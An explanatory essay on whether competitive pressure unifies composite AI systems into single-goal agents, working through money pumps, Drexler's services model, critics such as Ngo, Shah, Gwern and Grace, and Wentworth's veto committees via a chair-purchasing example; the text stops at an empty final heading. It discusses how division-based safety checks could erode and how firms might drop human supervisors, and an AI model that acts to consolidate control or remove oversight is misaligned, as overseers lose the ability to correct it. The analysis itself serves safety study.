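# Does competition push incoherent composite AI systems toward a single goal?

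## The argument that competition will unify composite AI systems

A composite AI system consists of several AI models or services, called components, each with its own task or objective. The components are joined by an orchestrator (a program that passes work between them and combines their answers), by fixed rules or by a market, so that no single component decides the joint output. Some writers on AI safety prefer composites to one all-purpose system because a system whose parts pursue different things has no single goal to pursue against its owners. Critics reply that this division will not last, because composites with conflicting components waste money and fall behind consistent rivals. They expect builders to keep repairing composites until they act on one goal.

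The dispute matters for safety because people can have the components of a divided system check one another, and no single component can turn the whole system to its own purpose. If competition unifies the components, a safety plan that relies on their division gradually fails as a by-product of ordinary improvements, perhaps without anyone choosing that result.

Take a company that buys chairs through a composite purchasing system with three components. A price service looks for the cheapest chair, a quality service for the best-made one, and a delivery service for the shortest wait. Three suppliers make offers (the figures are invented):

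| Supplier | Price per chair | Quality out of 10 | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $100 | 6 | 5 days |
| Birch | $110 | 9 | 9 days |
| Cedar | $120 | 8 | 2 days |

The orchestrator compares offers two at a time and takes the one that at least two services favour. Alder beats Birch because it is cheaper and faster, Birch beats Cedar because it is cheaper and better made, and Cedar beats Alder because it is better made and faster. The system's preferences are therefore cyclic, even though each service ranks the offers consistently. The cycle appears only when the orchestrator combines their votes.

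Decision theorists call choices coherent when they could all come from one consistent ranking of outcomes and one consistent set of probabilities. The purchasing system's choices are incoherent because they run in a circle, which no consistent ranking can do. An expected utility maximiser chooses coherently. It gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Suppose the company decides that a point of quality is worth $10 a chair and that a day's wait costs $2. Alder then scores 60 − 100 − 10 = −50, Birch −38 and Cedar −44 (the scores are negative only because they leave out the value of having a chair at all). This ranks Birch first, Cedar second and Alder third, so no sequence of comparisons can lead back to where it began.

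An uncertain option's score is the average of its possible outcomes' scores, weighted by probability. For example, Birch's nine days might be the average wait given an 80% chance of 5 days and a 20% chance of 25 days. Those outcomes score −30 and −70, and their weighted average is again −38.

### The five steps

The argument that competition will unify composite AI systems has no single author. It combines a result from decision theory with claims that several people made about AI in general, mostly in a debate that ran from 2019 to 2021.

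1. Components with conflicting objectives make joint choices that no single consistent ranking could produce.
2. Inconsistent choices cost money. Some of the loss is waste, when one component undoes another's work, and some is exploitation, when an outsider notices the inconsistency and charges for it.
3. Rivals whose choices are consistent keep that money and gain ground, and builders and buyers notice.
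4. Builders repair the composite, and the natural repair is a common objective for all its components.
5. As builders repeat such repairs, composites drift toward acting on one goal.

The waste in step 2 can happen without an adversary. For example, the delivery service reserves express freight for Cedar's chairs, the orchestrator moves the order to Birch, and the company pays a cancellation fee. Exploitation does require an adversary, and the textbook case is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the system when offered, that leaves it where it began but with less money.

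Katja Grace (2021) gave a milder example of this kind of loss in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. Each decision looks like an improvement, but the program weighs money against access differently each time.

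A builder who finds the circle in the chair example has at least two options. One is to patch the system, for example by adding a rule that it never changes supplier after it has ordered. A patch stops that particular loss and leaves the components' goals as they were. The other is to unify the system by making all components serve one objective or one set of trade-offs, such as the $10 and $2 rates above. Step 4 of the argument holds only if builders choose unification or end up there after enough patches.

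### Drexler's services

Much of this debate began with Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task, whereas earlier writers had mostly pictured a single agent with its own goals. In his model, which he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), the collection as a whole would have general ability, including the ability to develop new services, and no unified agent would need to have it.

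Drexler accepts step 1 but denies that it describes a defect. He argues that a single service can easily satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, the axioms under which an agent's choices amount to maximising expected utility. A program that does nothing satisfies them, and so does any agent that acts only once. A system of such services need not satisfy them, because there is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and because game theory shows that rational agents can settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them than another possible outcome. A client may also want services to disagree, for example by having one propose a plan and another criticise it.

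He also disputed the later steps. He argued that buyers pay to have a car driven or a theorem proved, and that a unified agent adds nothing they would pay extra for. In his view, competition makes systems more specialised. An efficient racing car cannot carry a load of passengers, and an efficient translation program has no machinery for planning routes. If he is right, the competition in step 3 pushes composite systems toward more specialised parts and away from merging into one agent.

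Drexler made an exception for decisions that require speed. In missile guidance or financial trading, he expected competitors to hand decisions to AI systems, while for slower strategic decisions people could take suggestions from those systems and still make the choice themselves. He granted that mind-like, goal-directed systems might be an attractor, a type that development tends toward, and asked how wide the region around it was. He also warned that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and called for further study of the conditions that prevent it.

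### The critics

Rohin Shah (2019), an AI safety researcher who summarised the report in a post of the same title, doubted its economic argument. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end (as one piece, from raw input to final result) had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from hand-designed stages, and he thought robotics was following. He therefore expected services to come first, because structured approaches work sooner and with less computing power, and then to lose to a single integrated system at most tasks. In the discussion below the post, he described a gradual replacement, one task at a time, as computing power, data and model capacity grew.

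In an email reply that Shah posted in part, Drexler attributed the belief that unified agents are more efficient to "an illusion of simplicity," because drawing one box around all the mechanisms hides them without removing any.

A commenter in the same thread, jvmncs, described how a composite could become unified without anyone redesigning it. For example, a language service might supply a keyboard corrector, a text classifier and a translator. Builders would have reason to let each of these send its errors back to the language service as training signals, because this would improve the shared service for all three. If this were done across the network, the composite would in effect be trained as one system. The commenter conjectured that such a network would be equivalent to some utility-maximising agent. Nobody in the thread proved this, and the training signals would first have to add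 up to one quantity. The comment still gives the most concrete mechanism for step 4 in the exchange. It also treats modular and unified as ends of a spectrum, along which builders can move gradually.

Shah distinguished whether a system is modular or integrated from whether it pursues long-term goals, a distinction the five steps blur. He thought it reasonable to expect that integrated systems would still specialise in bounded tasks, though he worried that training might produce a search for goals inside them. His objection therefore supports the claim that components will merge much more than the claim that the whole system will have a single goal.

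Another critic, Richard Ngo, argued in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that services with common needs would merge. He reasoned that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of their tasks, so if many services need similar faculties, one system that holds them once will be more efficient than many that each hold a copy. He added that many tasks are hard to divide. When writing his reply, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind, and he could not see how separate services would share that work.

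Ngo also made the argument closest to step 5. He argued that when a chief executive can no longer improve on the advice of one AI service or the execution of another, the firm has no reason to keep the chief executive. The narrow services then consolidate into one decision-making system, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous. Even without such a merger, some service has to combine the others for new tasks, and it would need the broad knowledge of the world and long horizons that the services model tried to leave out. Ngo expected unified agents to overtake service systems eventually, but he thought service systems were much less likely to cause a catastrophe, so the disagreement was about how long they would last. The economist Robin Hanson later answered such critics by drawing on the history of firms and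 industries.

Peter McCluskey, another commenter on Shah's post, argued that modular software is not enough to keep behaviour bounded in Drexler's picture. People must also refrain from giving the software very broad goals, and even "cure cancer" is probably too broad. He thought one of the weakest parts of the case was its assumption that responsible organisations would build powerful services well before anyone else. By this reasoning, the purchasing system stays divided only while the company keeps asking for prices, grades and delivery dates, rather than telling the orchestrator to raise profits.

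Gwern makes a separate argument about competition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an undated essay with examples up to GPT-3 (2020). Gwern compares tools, which only advise a human, with agents, which act. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the rest can make the program more than twice as fast, so a firm that removes the supervisor wins. Gwern adds that an agent can do at least as well as a tool because it can always decline to act, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps. Law, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow the change, Gwern writes, "but the pressure will always be there."

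Gwern's argument supports step 3 by analogy, because a purchasing system that waits for reports from three services is slower than a rival that consults one. It gives little support to steps 4 and 5, because Gwern contrasts advising with acting, and a composite system can act without a human and still have divided objectives.

These forecasts date from before 2021, and the technology has since developed in a way that neither side quite described. Developers now build many different products on one large pretrained model, which favours Ngo on shared faculties and counts against Drexler's expectation that general ability would come from many separately developed specialists. This does not settle whether a composite system will come to have a single goal, because the chair company could run its price, quality and delivery services on three copies of the same model with different instructions,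 and the circle in the table would remain.

### How the pressure would act

Grace identified three ways this argument could affect real systems. A system may reform its own conflicting preferences because they put it at a disadvantage. Deliberate design or selection for success may make a system more coherent. Or coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones.

Grace developed only the first route. She expected the other two to be similar but said she had not thought them through. This is a problem for the argument about composites, which depends mostly on those two. None of the three purchasing services looks at the joint choices, so none can find or correct the circle. The company can find it in its invoices and correct it, and a competitor with a better system can profit from it.

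Grace was also answering Shah's older argument that coherence predicts nothing because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home hasn't been tricked if she wanted the trip. Grace replied that what matters is the relation between behaviour and what is going on inside. Two parked cars look the same from the street if the couple in one is enjoying the view and the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea, but only the second car is likely to move once the argument ends. Her reply is stronger for composites than for a single opaque model, because the company can see what each component is for and that the components conflict.

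Grace guessed that a reformed system would resemble the old one with less conflict. She expected a creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one to settle on a fixed rate, say twelve, rather than acquire a new desire. It would also pursue its goals more forcefully. Two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driving seat travel less far in any direction than either would alone, and a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities spends much of its effort reversing its own decisions.

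She was cautious about how strong the pressure is, since it has evidently not made humans coherent over hundreds of thousands of years. In the Allais paradox, for example, people make two choices between gambles, and many people's choices fit no single utility function. She added that computers have quickly matched abilities that took evolution and culture a very long time to develop, so the human record is a weak guide to how fast AI will change. The human case does show that an incentive can exist for a very long time without prevailing.

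Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists four conditions that must hold before the incentive to be coherent changes a system from within. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, the realistic loss must be large enough to deserve attention, the prospect of that loss must move the system to become coherent, and the system must be able to alter its own preferences. Similar conditions apply to an outsider with power over the system, such as its maker. But makers want a system that serves their preferences, which makes it coherent only to the extent that those preferences are coherent. If the chair company's finance and facilities departments disagree about what a day's delay costs, neither has a reason to welcome a purchasing system that consistently uses the other's figure.

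### Three things that "unity" can mean

If the competitive pressure is real and the company acts on it, the purchasing system could become unified in any of three senses. Authors in this debate switch between them.

The composite system could make choices that look consistent from outside. If the orchestrator records every offer it has given up and refuses to return to one, a sequence of swaps from Alder to Cedar to Birch stops at Birch. An outsider watching the orders would see nothing that conflicts with ranking Birch first, Cedar second and Alder last, although the three services disagree as much as before.

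The company could give the system one shared objective by retraining or instructing all three services to score every offer at $10 a quality point and $2 a day. Given the same information, they would then reach the same answer, and the quality service would no longer favor a better chair than the company's rates justify.

Alternatively, one component could take control. If the delivery service always makes the final decision, the system consistently buys from Cedar at $120 a chair. Ngo's overseer is another example, since it would use the other services as instruments whatever their objectives. Such a system is no longer a composite in the sense defined above, because one component decides its output.

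Steps 1 to 3 create pressure only toward the first outcome, because losses come from inconsistent choices and an exploiter never sees the objectives behind those choices. Step 4 assumes the second outcome, and the third needs a further reason, such as speed or the convenience of a single point of control. Drexler's safeguard, a critic with a different objective from the planner's, can survive the first outcome. Under the second, the critic remains but judges by the planner's standard, and under the third, the overseer can ignore it.

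## How a money pump works on a composite system

The chair company's purchasing system is open to a complete money pump because its votes form a circle. From best to worst, the price service ranks the suppliers Alder, Birch, Cedar; the quality service ranks them Birch, Cedar, Alder; and the delivery service ranks them Cedar, Alder, Birch.

Suppose the company has ordered one chair from Alder, and a broker offers to move the order to another supplier for $1. The broker proposes Cedar, then Birch, then Alder again.

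| Swap | Services in favour | Service against | Fees paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder to Cedar | quality, delivery | price | $1 |
| Cedar to Birch | price, quality | delivery | $2 |
| Birch to Alder | price, delivery | quality | $3 |

The chair's price rises by $20 on the swap to Cedar and falls by $10 on each of the other two, so those changes cancel and only the fees remain. After one lap the company has its original order and $3 less, and the broker can start again. Any service that gives money any weight ranks this result below refusing every offer. The lap is therefore dominated, meaning worse by the system's own standards than another available option, even though each service voted for two of the three swaps.

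The broker can complete the lap only if both services in each majority still favour the swap after counting the fee. The price service saves $10 by moving to Birch and another $10 by moving to Alder, so it would vote for either swap at any fee below $10. The other two services outvote it on the swap to Cedar. If those two ignore money, as specialised services might, nothing in the system limits what the broker can charge at that step.

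The Marquis de Condorcet described majority cycles in 1785. Schwartz explains in *Cycles and Social Choice* that they make any choice unstable, because whatever the group picks, some voters have the power to reject it for an option they like more. One person's preferences can also form such a cycle. Gustafsson notes in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that Kenneth May described in 1954 a person who judges options on three criteria and prefers whichever is better on at least two. The purchasing system follows May's rule, with a separate program for each criterion.

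### Two prices for the same chair

A composite system can also lose money to a trader without any voting. Suppose one of the company's services sells surplus furniture and values a stored chair at $17, while another furnishes new offices and values the same chair at $21. A trader buys the chair from the sales service for $18 and sells it to the furnishing service for $20. Each service records a gain of $1, but the company has lost $2 and owns the same chair as before.

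Both services are coherent on their own. The inconsistency is between them, and the trader needs to know only their two prices. For example, suppose one service sells for 20 cents a ticket that pays $1 when a delivery is late, and another buys such tickets for 30 cents. A trader who buys from the first and sells to the second makes 10 cents whether or not the delivery is late, which is a Dutch book against the company. *Should we agree?* (2022), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, makes a similar point about beliefs. It argues that, in betting arguments, requiring two people to give the same proposition the same probability has the same structure as requiring one person to give two logically equivalent propositions the same probability.

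These losses differ from the waste in Grace's examples of alternating drivers and rotating chief executives, who undo one another's work without anyone profiting. In another of her examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The shop may only have posted a price, but Grace points out that you and the AI together could have done better.

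The difference between a money pump and waste matters for the claim that competition repairs composite systems. A trader who finds a pump profits from it and so has a reason to repeat it, and other traders have a reason to look for it. Waste gives traders no such reason and grows only as fast as the company's own activity. The company may tolerate it for years if finding the cause would cost more than the waste does.

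### What a pump needs

The broker's scheme depends on four conditions, and the company can stop it by removing any one of them.

- **A counterparty who knows the pattern.** The broker does not need to see the services' rankings. Three test offers, one for each pair of suppliers, reveal the circle.
- **Repeated offers.** The system must be willing to reopen an order it has already placed, and the broker must be able to deliver all three suppliers' chairs in case the system stops partway.
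- **No memory of past trades.** The orchestrator must judge each swap by comparing the two suppliers in front of it, without regard to what it gave up or paid earlier.
- **Fees below the strength of preference.** The swap must still look like an improvement after the fee.

Gustafsson treats the last of these as a requirement of rationality. He argues that an agent that strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so it would pay some amount, however small, to get it. An agent that cares only about whole units, such as cents, might refuse to give up even one. Gustafsson's answer is that an exploiter can ask it to accept a small probability of losing a cent. The exploiter then collects only some of the time but still risks nothing.

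The exploiter needs a safe position, which rules out some schemes that look profitable in theory. Gustafsson considers one in which an agent with cyclic preferences always pays for one of three things it could have had for free, but nobody can predict which one. He rejects it as a method of exploitation because the exploiter may have to give up something valuable to collect the fee. Similarly, if a broker moves the chair order to Cedar and the system then stops trading, the broker has sold one switch of supplier for $1, and the company may be content with it.

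### From Mr. S. to the upfront pump

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) contains the first money pump in print and credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In the example, Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when it means $500 less in salary, but the higher salary when the difference reaches $1,000. His department head charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate and another $25 to move to full professor, then offers him the assistant post again for another fee.

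Davidson and colleagues thought the deeper problem was that such preferences leave no rational choice, because whichever post Mr. S. takes, he prefers another. They also described preferences as dispositions of individuals "(or firms, families, countries)", so they did not limit the question to single minds.

In 1986 Frederic Schick objected that Mr. S. could notice the pattern after two payments and refuse to trade further. Edward McClennen added in 1990 that Mr. S. could resolve in advance to avoid any series of trades that ends in exploitation. Both reject the assumption that the agent has no memory or plan.

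A related defence is foresight. Suppose the purchasing system knows the broker's whole schedule and the dealing ends as soon as it refuses an offer. The orchestrator can work backward from the last offer, a method called backward induction. It predicts the majority would accept the final swap from Birch to Alder, so accepting Birch means ending with Alder and $3 in fees, while staying with Cedar means having paid $1. The quality and delivery services favour Cedar, so the system takes Cedar and stops. The pump fails because the system has paid for only one switch, which its majority wanted.

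Foresight does not help against a different schedule, however. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, constructed a problem that catches agents who plan ahead. In the chair example, the broker announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the dealing:

1. Pay $1 and keep the Alder order.
2. Swap Alder for Birch at no charge.
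3. Swap Alder for Cedar at no charge.

At the last offer, the quality and delivery services would accept Cedar, so if the system refused Birch, it would end up with Cedar. The price and quality services favour Birch over Cedar, so the system would accept Birch. If it refused to pay the $1, it would therefore end up with Birch. The price and delivery services favour Alder, even at $101, over Birch at $110, so the system pays $1 to keep an order it already had.

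Earlier pumps of this kind relied on the doubtful assumption that an agent would still trust its own rationality after making an irrational choice. The 2020 version avoids this assumption because the move selected by backward induction always ends the dealing. Gustafsson extends the problem until the agent pays more than $1,000,000, provided that its preferences stay the same when every option becomes cheaper or more expensive by the same small amount.

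The announced schedule works on a purchasing system that plans ahead, but not on one that considers only the current offer. The second system would refuse to pay $1 for nothing, refuse Birch and then take Cedar for free. The simple lap would still work on it, so a broker has to know how the orchestrator reasons as well as how the services rank the suppliers.

Some philosophers doubt that the money pump's lesson depends on trading. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that Mr. S. would have a problem even if he chose just once among all three posts, because he would prefer some other post to whichever he picked. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replied that preferences between pairs do not settle what someone prefers among three. Mr. S. could choose at random, for example, or consider the three posts together in some other way.

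Levy's reply fits the purchasing system well. If the orchestrator collects all three offers and gives each supplier two points for each first place and one for each second place, Alder, Birch and Cedar all score three. The orchestrator can then break the tie with a rule, such as taking the earliest offer. The cycle returns only if the orchestrator reopens the order and compares two suppliers at a time.

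*On money pumps* (2001), by Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden, gives a more general result. They formally define invulnerability to money pumps and add a requirement they call maximal opportunism, roughly that an agent take the gains open to it. They show that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. To derive choices that follow a single ordering, they had to add two further conditions. An agent can therefore be safe from money pumps without being an expected utility maximiser, which weakens the argument that builders will create a single goal because they will stop the losses.

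Philosophers are still finding preferences that money pumps can exploit. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that, under general conditions, these include the common tendencies to avoid or seek bets whose odds are unknown. A company might deliberately make a service avoid such bets when it judges new suppliers without a track record. The company would then have to weigh the value of that caution against the possibility of a pump.

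### What the patches cost

Gustafsson rejects Schick's and McClennen's solution for rational agents. He argues that an agent that keeps to a plan after coming to prefer something else chooses against its own preference, and that adopting a plan does not remove the ability to abandon it. Binding itself to the plan is a separate option that may be unavailable or have a price.

This objection is much weaker when applied to a composite system. The company can write a rule into the orchestrator that the services' votes cannot override, and it need not care whether the orchestrator is rational in a philosopher's sense. It only has to consider what the rule would cost.

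The simplest fix is a spending cap. If the orchestrator may spend at most $3 in swap fees on an order, the broker can run the cycle only once per order. A company that places 1,000 orders a year could still lose $3,000. The cap also blocks useful swaps. If Alder's factory burns down after the system has reached the cap, the order stays with Alder until a person intervenes.

A memory rule stops the pump sooner, but the supplier the order ends with then depends on the one it started with, even if the broker makes the same offers. For example, the orchestrator might refuse to return to any supplier it has given up. A comment under *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a stricter rule, under which the agent never chooses anything it prefers less than an option it has turned down. The comment presents this rule as a defence for agents with incomplete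 preferences, which can follow it without ever acting against a preference. Agents with cyclic preferences can't.

| Order starts with | Never return to a supplier given up | Never take a supplier that loses to one given up |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | ends with Birch, $2 in fees | ends with Cedar, $1 in fees |
| Birch | ends with Cedar, $2 in fees | ends with Alder, $1 in fees |
| Cedar | ends with Alder, $2 in fees | ends with Birch, $1 in fees |

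At the company's rates of $10 and $2, Birch is worth $12 more to it than Alder. Under the stricter rule, an order that begins with Birch ends with Alder, which leaves the company $13 worse off after the fee. Without that rule, four laps of the pump would have cost it $12. The stricter rule prevents endless losses, but the system can still make a bad choice once.

Under a unanimity rule, the system changes supplier only if all three services agree. Each swap in the circle has one service against it, so the broker earns nothing. But the order stays with whichever supplier had it first, and one objection blocks even a large improvement. Suppose a fourth supplier offers chairs at $101 with a quality of 10 and a one-day wait. At the company's rates, this offer is worth $47 more per chair than Alder's, but the price service vetoes it because the price is $1 higher.

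The same rule would protect the company in the two-price case if the furnishing service could veto sales of surplus chairs. It would object to selling for $18 a chair it values at $21. A simpler fix is to make the sales service offer each chair internally before offering it to outsiders.

If all three services instead use the company's own rates, the system pays $1 to move from Alder to Cedar and $1 to move from Cedar to Birch, gaining $6 before the fee each time. It then refuses to go back to Alder, so the broker earns $2 for two real improvements. The system has escaped the pump through unification, which in Gustafsson's terms supports the money-pump argument. If an agent has to change its preferences to escape, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments."

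Shared goals may not always prevent exploitation, though. Wlodek Rabinowicz and a co-author used a puzzle about hats to try to show that a clever bookmaker could exploit a group whose members share the same goals and starting probabilities and reason flawlessly, as long as they receive different information and decide independently. A composite with one objective and no shared memory is in much the same position.

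### Who would do the pumping

The standard objection, as Christensen (1996) reports it, is that there are no clever bookies who know a person's degrees of belief and can force them to bet. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, agreed that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that one can refuse to do business with them. He still thought that vulnerability to a Dutch book shows that a person holds two contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction, whether or not anyone takes advantage of it.

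That defence saves the philosophical argument but does little to support a forecast about markets, which needs someone to lose money. One commenter in the forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* called the model fairly useless unless agents had "hard-coded" intransitive preferences, and therefore not much of a practical worry in AI. The purchasing system comes close to having such preferences, since its majority rule is a line of code that applies to every order. It also cannot refuse to deal with a suspicious broker unless someone has given a component that job.

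Even where exploiters exist, competition among them may remove their profits. Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that in a competitive market no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own, even if their preferences are unusual. A monopolist could exploit some of the same consumers. Their model concerns choices over time and people who misjudge their own future behaviour, so it applies to the chair example only by analogy, but the same mechanism works there. If several brokers want the company's $1 fees, each has a reason to undercut the others, and the fee falls toward the cost of processing a swap.

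This protection fails when trades have processing costs. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) considered markets with transaction costs and found losing sequences plausible only when agents have inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. The purchasing services have no beliefs about how the next vote will go. With enough competition, then, brokers would make almost nothing from the system, but the system would still pay the processing cost each time it went round the cycle.

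The system could also cycle through the suppliers without a broker. Suppose the order is a standing one, each amendment costs $1 to administer, and the orchestrator checks the current supplier against one alternative every night. If it checks Cedar, Birch and Alder in that order, it switches every night and returns to its original supplier every three nights, at a cost of $365 a year. If it checks them in the reverse order, it switches every second night and loses about half as much. Nobody has studied the system or intended the loss, and the suppliers see only an indecisive customer. A knowing counterparty is therefore unnecessary when the system generates its own offers.

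A builder deciding whether to redesign a composite system needs to know how much it would lose in practice. That depends on facts the theory leaves out, as Gustafsson says. He does not assume that pump situations are likely or claim that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. His argument needs only one possible situation in which the preferences force an agent to pay for what it could have kept. When an earlier critic complained that the losses might be negligible, Schick answered that any payment is enough, because the exploitation itself signals irrationality.

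The risk of a money pump depends on how the services' rankings are related. Three services can each rank three suppliers in six ways, which makes 216 combinations, and 12 of them produce a majority cycle. If every combination were equally likely, one order in 18 would be vulnerable to the pump. A company with 1,000 orders a year that lost $3 in one lap of the pump on each vulnerable order would then lose about $167 a year. But real rankings are rarely independent. If the best chairs are always the most expensive, the price and quality services rank the suppliers in opposite orders, so the delivery service decides every vote and no cycle can occur.

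## Whether avoiding exploitation requires a single goal

When the chair company required all three services to approve any change of supplier, the broker earned nothing and the services kept their separate aims. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, based a general argument on arrangements like this in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagined someone who won't trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Nobody can take this person through a cycle of trades, because the person won't make the first one.

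Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. The person does not prefer either pizza but is not indifferent between them. An indifferent person would swap if someone added a cent to the other pizza, and this person might not. No utility function can represent these preferences, because if the pizzas had equal utility, the person would swap for the extra cent, and if they had unequal utility, the person would prefer one of them.

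A committee whose members can each veto a change behaves this way. If one member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever pizza it has. Wentworth also argued the converse, that a veto committee can reproduce any cycle-free preferences over a finite list of options. Each member ranks the options, and the committee accepts a change only if no member ranks the new option lower. In reply to a reader, he said that systems that detect a cycle and refuse to repeat it also behave like such a committee. By that reasoning, a company's orchestrator would still behave like a veto committee if it were given a memory of past suppliers.

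His largest example was a financial market. Every trader may maximise a utility function, and outsiders may find nothing to exploit, yet the market as a whole generally has no utility function. What it holds at a given set of prices depends on which traders grew rich along the way, and the traders will never agree to redistribute their wealth. (Economists say that such a market has no representative agent. One reader reported that he and Ryan Kidd had searched the economics literature for a general proof and found none.)

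Wentworth expected selection to favour committees. A random change to a committee usually yields another committee, which still avoids cycles, whereas a random change to some other design is likely to introduce them. By this argument, competition would favour keeping the parts of a composite AI system separate.

He left uncertainty out of his argument, and Nau partly fills that gap in *The shape of incomplete preferences*. Nau removed the completeness condition from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and got a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. Such an agent prefers one gamble to another when every expected utility in the set ranks it higher, so it is again a committee with vetoes.

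### The contract that removes the vetoes

Wentworth later changed his mind. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, had objected that a market of utility maximisers would turn into a utility maximiser, and wrote up their conversation in *A Stylized Dialogue on John Wentworth's Claims About Markets*. Wentworth and David Lorell then developed the objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). A committee with vetoes may never pay a broker, but it can pass up gains its members could get by making a deal with each other.

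In their example, the two men have to share a pizza, and each has his own utilities.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David ranks anchovy above both toppings and John ranks it below both, so the pair has no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

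Suppose John and David hold a mushroom pizza and will get exactly two offers, first to swap mushroom for anchovy and then to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap because it would take him from 2 points to 1. They then have no anchovy to swap for pepperoni, so they eat mushroom. If John had agreed beforehand not to veto the first swap, and David not to veto the second, they would have eaten pepperoni and each gained one point.

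The contract is less attractive to John if the second offer may not come. Let q be the probability that it comes. With the contract, John gets pepperoni with probability q and anchovy otherwise, so he expects 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. That exceeds the 2 he already has only when q is more than one half. David expects 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q, which is always more than the 1 he already has. At q = 0.3, John would lose 0.4 and David would gain 1.7, so the deal is still possible if David can compensate John, perhaps by paying for the pizza.

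Wentworth and Lorell found that the men can share the gains without side payments by randomising the contract. Suppose they share a pizza on 100 evenings, of which 50 start with mushroom and 50 with anchovy. On 10 of the mushroom evenings someone offers anchovy, and on 40 of the anchovy evenings someone offers pepperoni.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
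|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 50 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 150 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 40 | 20 | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| John gives his up, David has a 1 in 4 chance of doing so | 40 | 50 | 10 | 210 | 160 |

If both men give up their vetoes, David loses, because he gives up anchovy far more often than John does. So John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability one quarter. On average, ten evenings move from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy evenings stays at fifty, while on net ten mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings, a change both men like.

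Wentworth and Lorell call a group's preferences strongly incomplete when the group prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. They argue that such a group can always gain from some randomised contract. They also show that if a group's preferences lack this pattern, a utility function fits its choices, provided that options it has no preference between count as having equal utility. A group that has signed every worthwhile contract therefore acts like a single utility maximiser.

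The chair example shows the same pattern. Under the unanimity rule, the company's system would move from Cedar to the fourth supplier, which is cheaper, better and faster than Cedar. It would not move from Cedar to Alder or from Alder to the fourth supplier, because at least one service would object to each move. If the system could reach the fourth supplier only by switching to Alder first, the vetoes would keep the order with Cedar.

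### Conditions on the contract

The contract has to bind the men after the draw, because whatever the result, one of them has reason to back out. Three times in four, David keeps his veto and John, who has already given his up, gets 140 points instead of the 150 he would have had without a contract. One time in four, David gives up his veto and gets 180 points instead of 200. This matters less in a composite system than between two people, because the builder can write the result of the draw into the orchestrator.

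The men also have to agree on the odds of the draw. With John's veto gone, any chance between one in eight and one in two leaves neither man worse off on average. John prefers one in two, which gives him all the gain, and David prefers one in eight. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this bargaining problem and that the bargaining could break down. They do not establish which set of preferences a more complicated group would end up with.

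The men in their model also, oddly, plan ahead when they sign the contract but judge each later swap only by the topping in front of them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest replacing each man's fixed utilities with the value of a pizza as something to trade, which would make him consistently far-sighted. But that value changes. A mushroom pizza that a man keeps in the hope of swapping it for a vegetarian's sausage pizza loses value as the evening ends, so the contract would have to set a policy for changing circumstances rather than a fixed ranking. Alternatively, they write, a designer or a training process might choose a short-sighted system's preferences beforehand, which describes a composite AI system quite well.

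The contract also depends on David and John expecting the same offers. If they don't, there may be no odds that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell thought that bets or insurance might solve this problem, but they didn't work out how.

Readers also pointed out that contracts may take more resources to arrange than they bring in, and that traders with private information cannot always reach an efficient deal (the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem). One reader imagined David and John stranded on an island with a rescue boat that can take only one of them. Neither would sign a contract that let the other leave, and no later trade could make up for being left behind. A builder can remove much of the private-information problem by inspecting a composite's components and setting their terms, but can't make up for an irreversible loss with a trade.

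### Thornley's reply

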